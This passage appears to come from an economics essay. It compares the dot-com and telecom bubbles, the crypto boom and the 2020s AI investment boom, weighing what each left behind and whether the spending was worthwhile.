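In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared US start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Companies funded when money was plentiful were more likely to fail, but those that went public were worth more and had more highly cited patents. The pattern also appeared among investments by the same venture firms, so an influx of inexperienced investors can't fully explain it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think that plentiful money lets investors back riskier ideas because start-ups can expect to find further funding. This is the best evidence that a hot market funds useful experiments, though it can't show whether the extra successes were worth the extra failures.

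Amazon is the most famous of those successes, and the boom probably saved it. It raised almost $700 million by selling convertible bonds in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked. Its shares fell from about $107 to less than $6 and took until October 2009 to recover. Cisco's shares took more than 25 years to recover, until December 2025, not counting inflation, which dividends partly offset.

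An investor who bought Amazon at its 1999 peak had about 40 times as much money at the end of 2025. But nobody could be sure in 1999 which company to buy. If the investor had split the purchase equally between Amazon and nineteen companies that went to zero, the money would only have doubled in 26 years, a return of about 2.7% a year. US government bonds paid more than 6% a year at the time of the purchase.

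Most of the benefit from the telecoms networks went to people who hadn't paid for them. Global Crossing's creditors accepted $250 million for about 61% of a company that had spent more than $10 billion on its network. The new owners could charge low prices, and cheap long-distance capacity helped companies such as YouTube and Netflix send video to millions of homes. It also made moving call centres and programming work to India practical. But the boom had left fewer good connections between the long-distance network and people's homes, and telephone and cable companies had to spend a great deal more on those.

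Much of the spare fibre would also have been cheap to add later. If money could earn *r* a year elsewhere, each dollar spent *n* years too early costs

(1 + *r*)^*n*

At 8% a year, a dollar spent eight years before it is needed costs $1.85. No one has convincingly measured the net benefit of the telecoms bubble, which is what users gained from having cheap capacity sooner, minus the extra cost of building early and the cost of cables that nobody ever needed.

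### Crypto's main legacy

Crypto left much less behind, since most of the money went to previous owners of tokens instead of paying for something new. Mining machines had little other use, but miners' power connections turned out to be useful for AI, which nobody had planned.

Stablecoins are the strongest evidence that the crypto boom was productive. They existed before the boom, but their total value rose from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to about $140 billion at its peak, and passed $300 billion in October 2025. People in countries with high inflation use them to hold dollars, and migrants use them to send money home. In July 2025 the United States passed a law requiring issuers to back each coin with cash or similarly safe assets, so the bust did lead to better rules, as Perez would expect.

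In 2025 people still used stablecoins mainly for trading crypto, and criminals also used them. The boom also paid for research in cryptography, including ways to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. These are real gains, but governments and banks could have paid for them with a tiny fraction of the money that went into tokens.

### What would remain of the AI investment?

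AI spending produces useful things, so it easily passes Janeway's first test. It passed the second more clearly before 2026, when hyperscalers began borrowing on a large scale. A harder problem is that much of the equipment is short-lived. Under the split used in the payback calculation, about $481 billion of the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending goes on servers that last six years and $259 billion on buildings that last twenty. If both lose value evenly over their lifetimes, only about $181 billion, a quarter of the total, would remain after six years. Fibre cables from 1999 remained usable for much longer than six years.

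The OECD has also warned, according to 冯, that AI hardware may become obsolete before it has paid for itself, which would hurt owners that had borrowed against it. The best AI chips offered 49% more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, computing that costs $100 now would cost about $45 in two years.

A crash could make the old chips useful for longer, though, because electricity and space would no longer be scarce. Universities and small companies might then rent computing power for little more than the cost of electricity, much as internet companies once bought cheap fibre capacity.

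Buildings and power connections should last for decades, but their value depends on where they are. A large grid connection near a city could serve a factory or another cloud company, while a half-finished data centre in a remote area may have no other user.

Skills, software and published research may last longer than the physical assets a boom leaves behind. Programmers who lost their jobs in 2001 took their skills to other companies, and AI researchers could do the same. If an AI developer goes bankrupt, anyone with suitable computers can keep running the models it released for download. Published methods are even less likely to be lost, but leading developers keep many of their best methods secret, and those could disappear with a failed company unless a buyer or former employees kept using them.

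### Might the money have done more elsewhere?

In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), thought AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year for a decade. Output would then be about 5% higher, a gain several times the loss in any of the crash scenarios. But much of that gain might have come without a bubble, so a fair test of the bubble counts only what its extra spending made possible or brought forward.

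If the boom brought those gains forward by two years, the total benefit would be about 5% × 2, or 10% of one year's world output. That is much more than the 3.9% lost in a crash that cost 1.3% a year for three years. If the boom brought the gains forward by only six months, the benefit would be 2.5%, less than the cost of the crash. Disappointed investors might also refuse to fund good projects for years afterwards, which would cancel some of the time gained.

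Slow adoption makes it harder to justify building AI capacity far ahead of demand, because some of the chips could be obsolete before customers know how to use them. According to Xinhua, the OECD found that fewer than 10% of people used AI intensively at work every day and that most companies using it had not yet reorganised their work around it.

The AI boom also takes money and people from other work. US venture funding outside AI has fallen since 2021, and AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates for other borrowers. Some of the engineers building data centres could have been modernising power grids or designing medical equipment.

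Whether that would have been better depends on where the money would have gone instead. A venture fund might have backed a promising drug company. The hyperscalers, which supplied much more of the money, would probably have bought back more of their own shares, as they were doing before the boom. Their shareholders might then have invested the cash in something useful or bought shares in another fashionable company.
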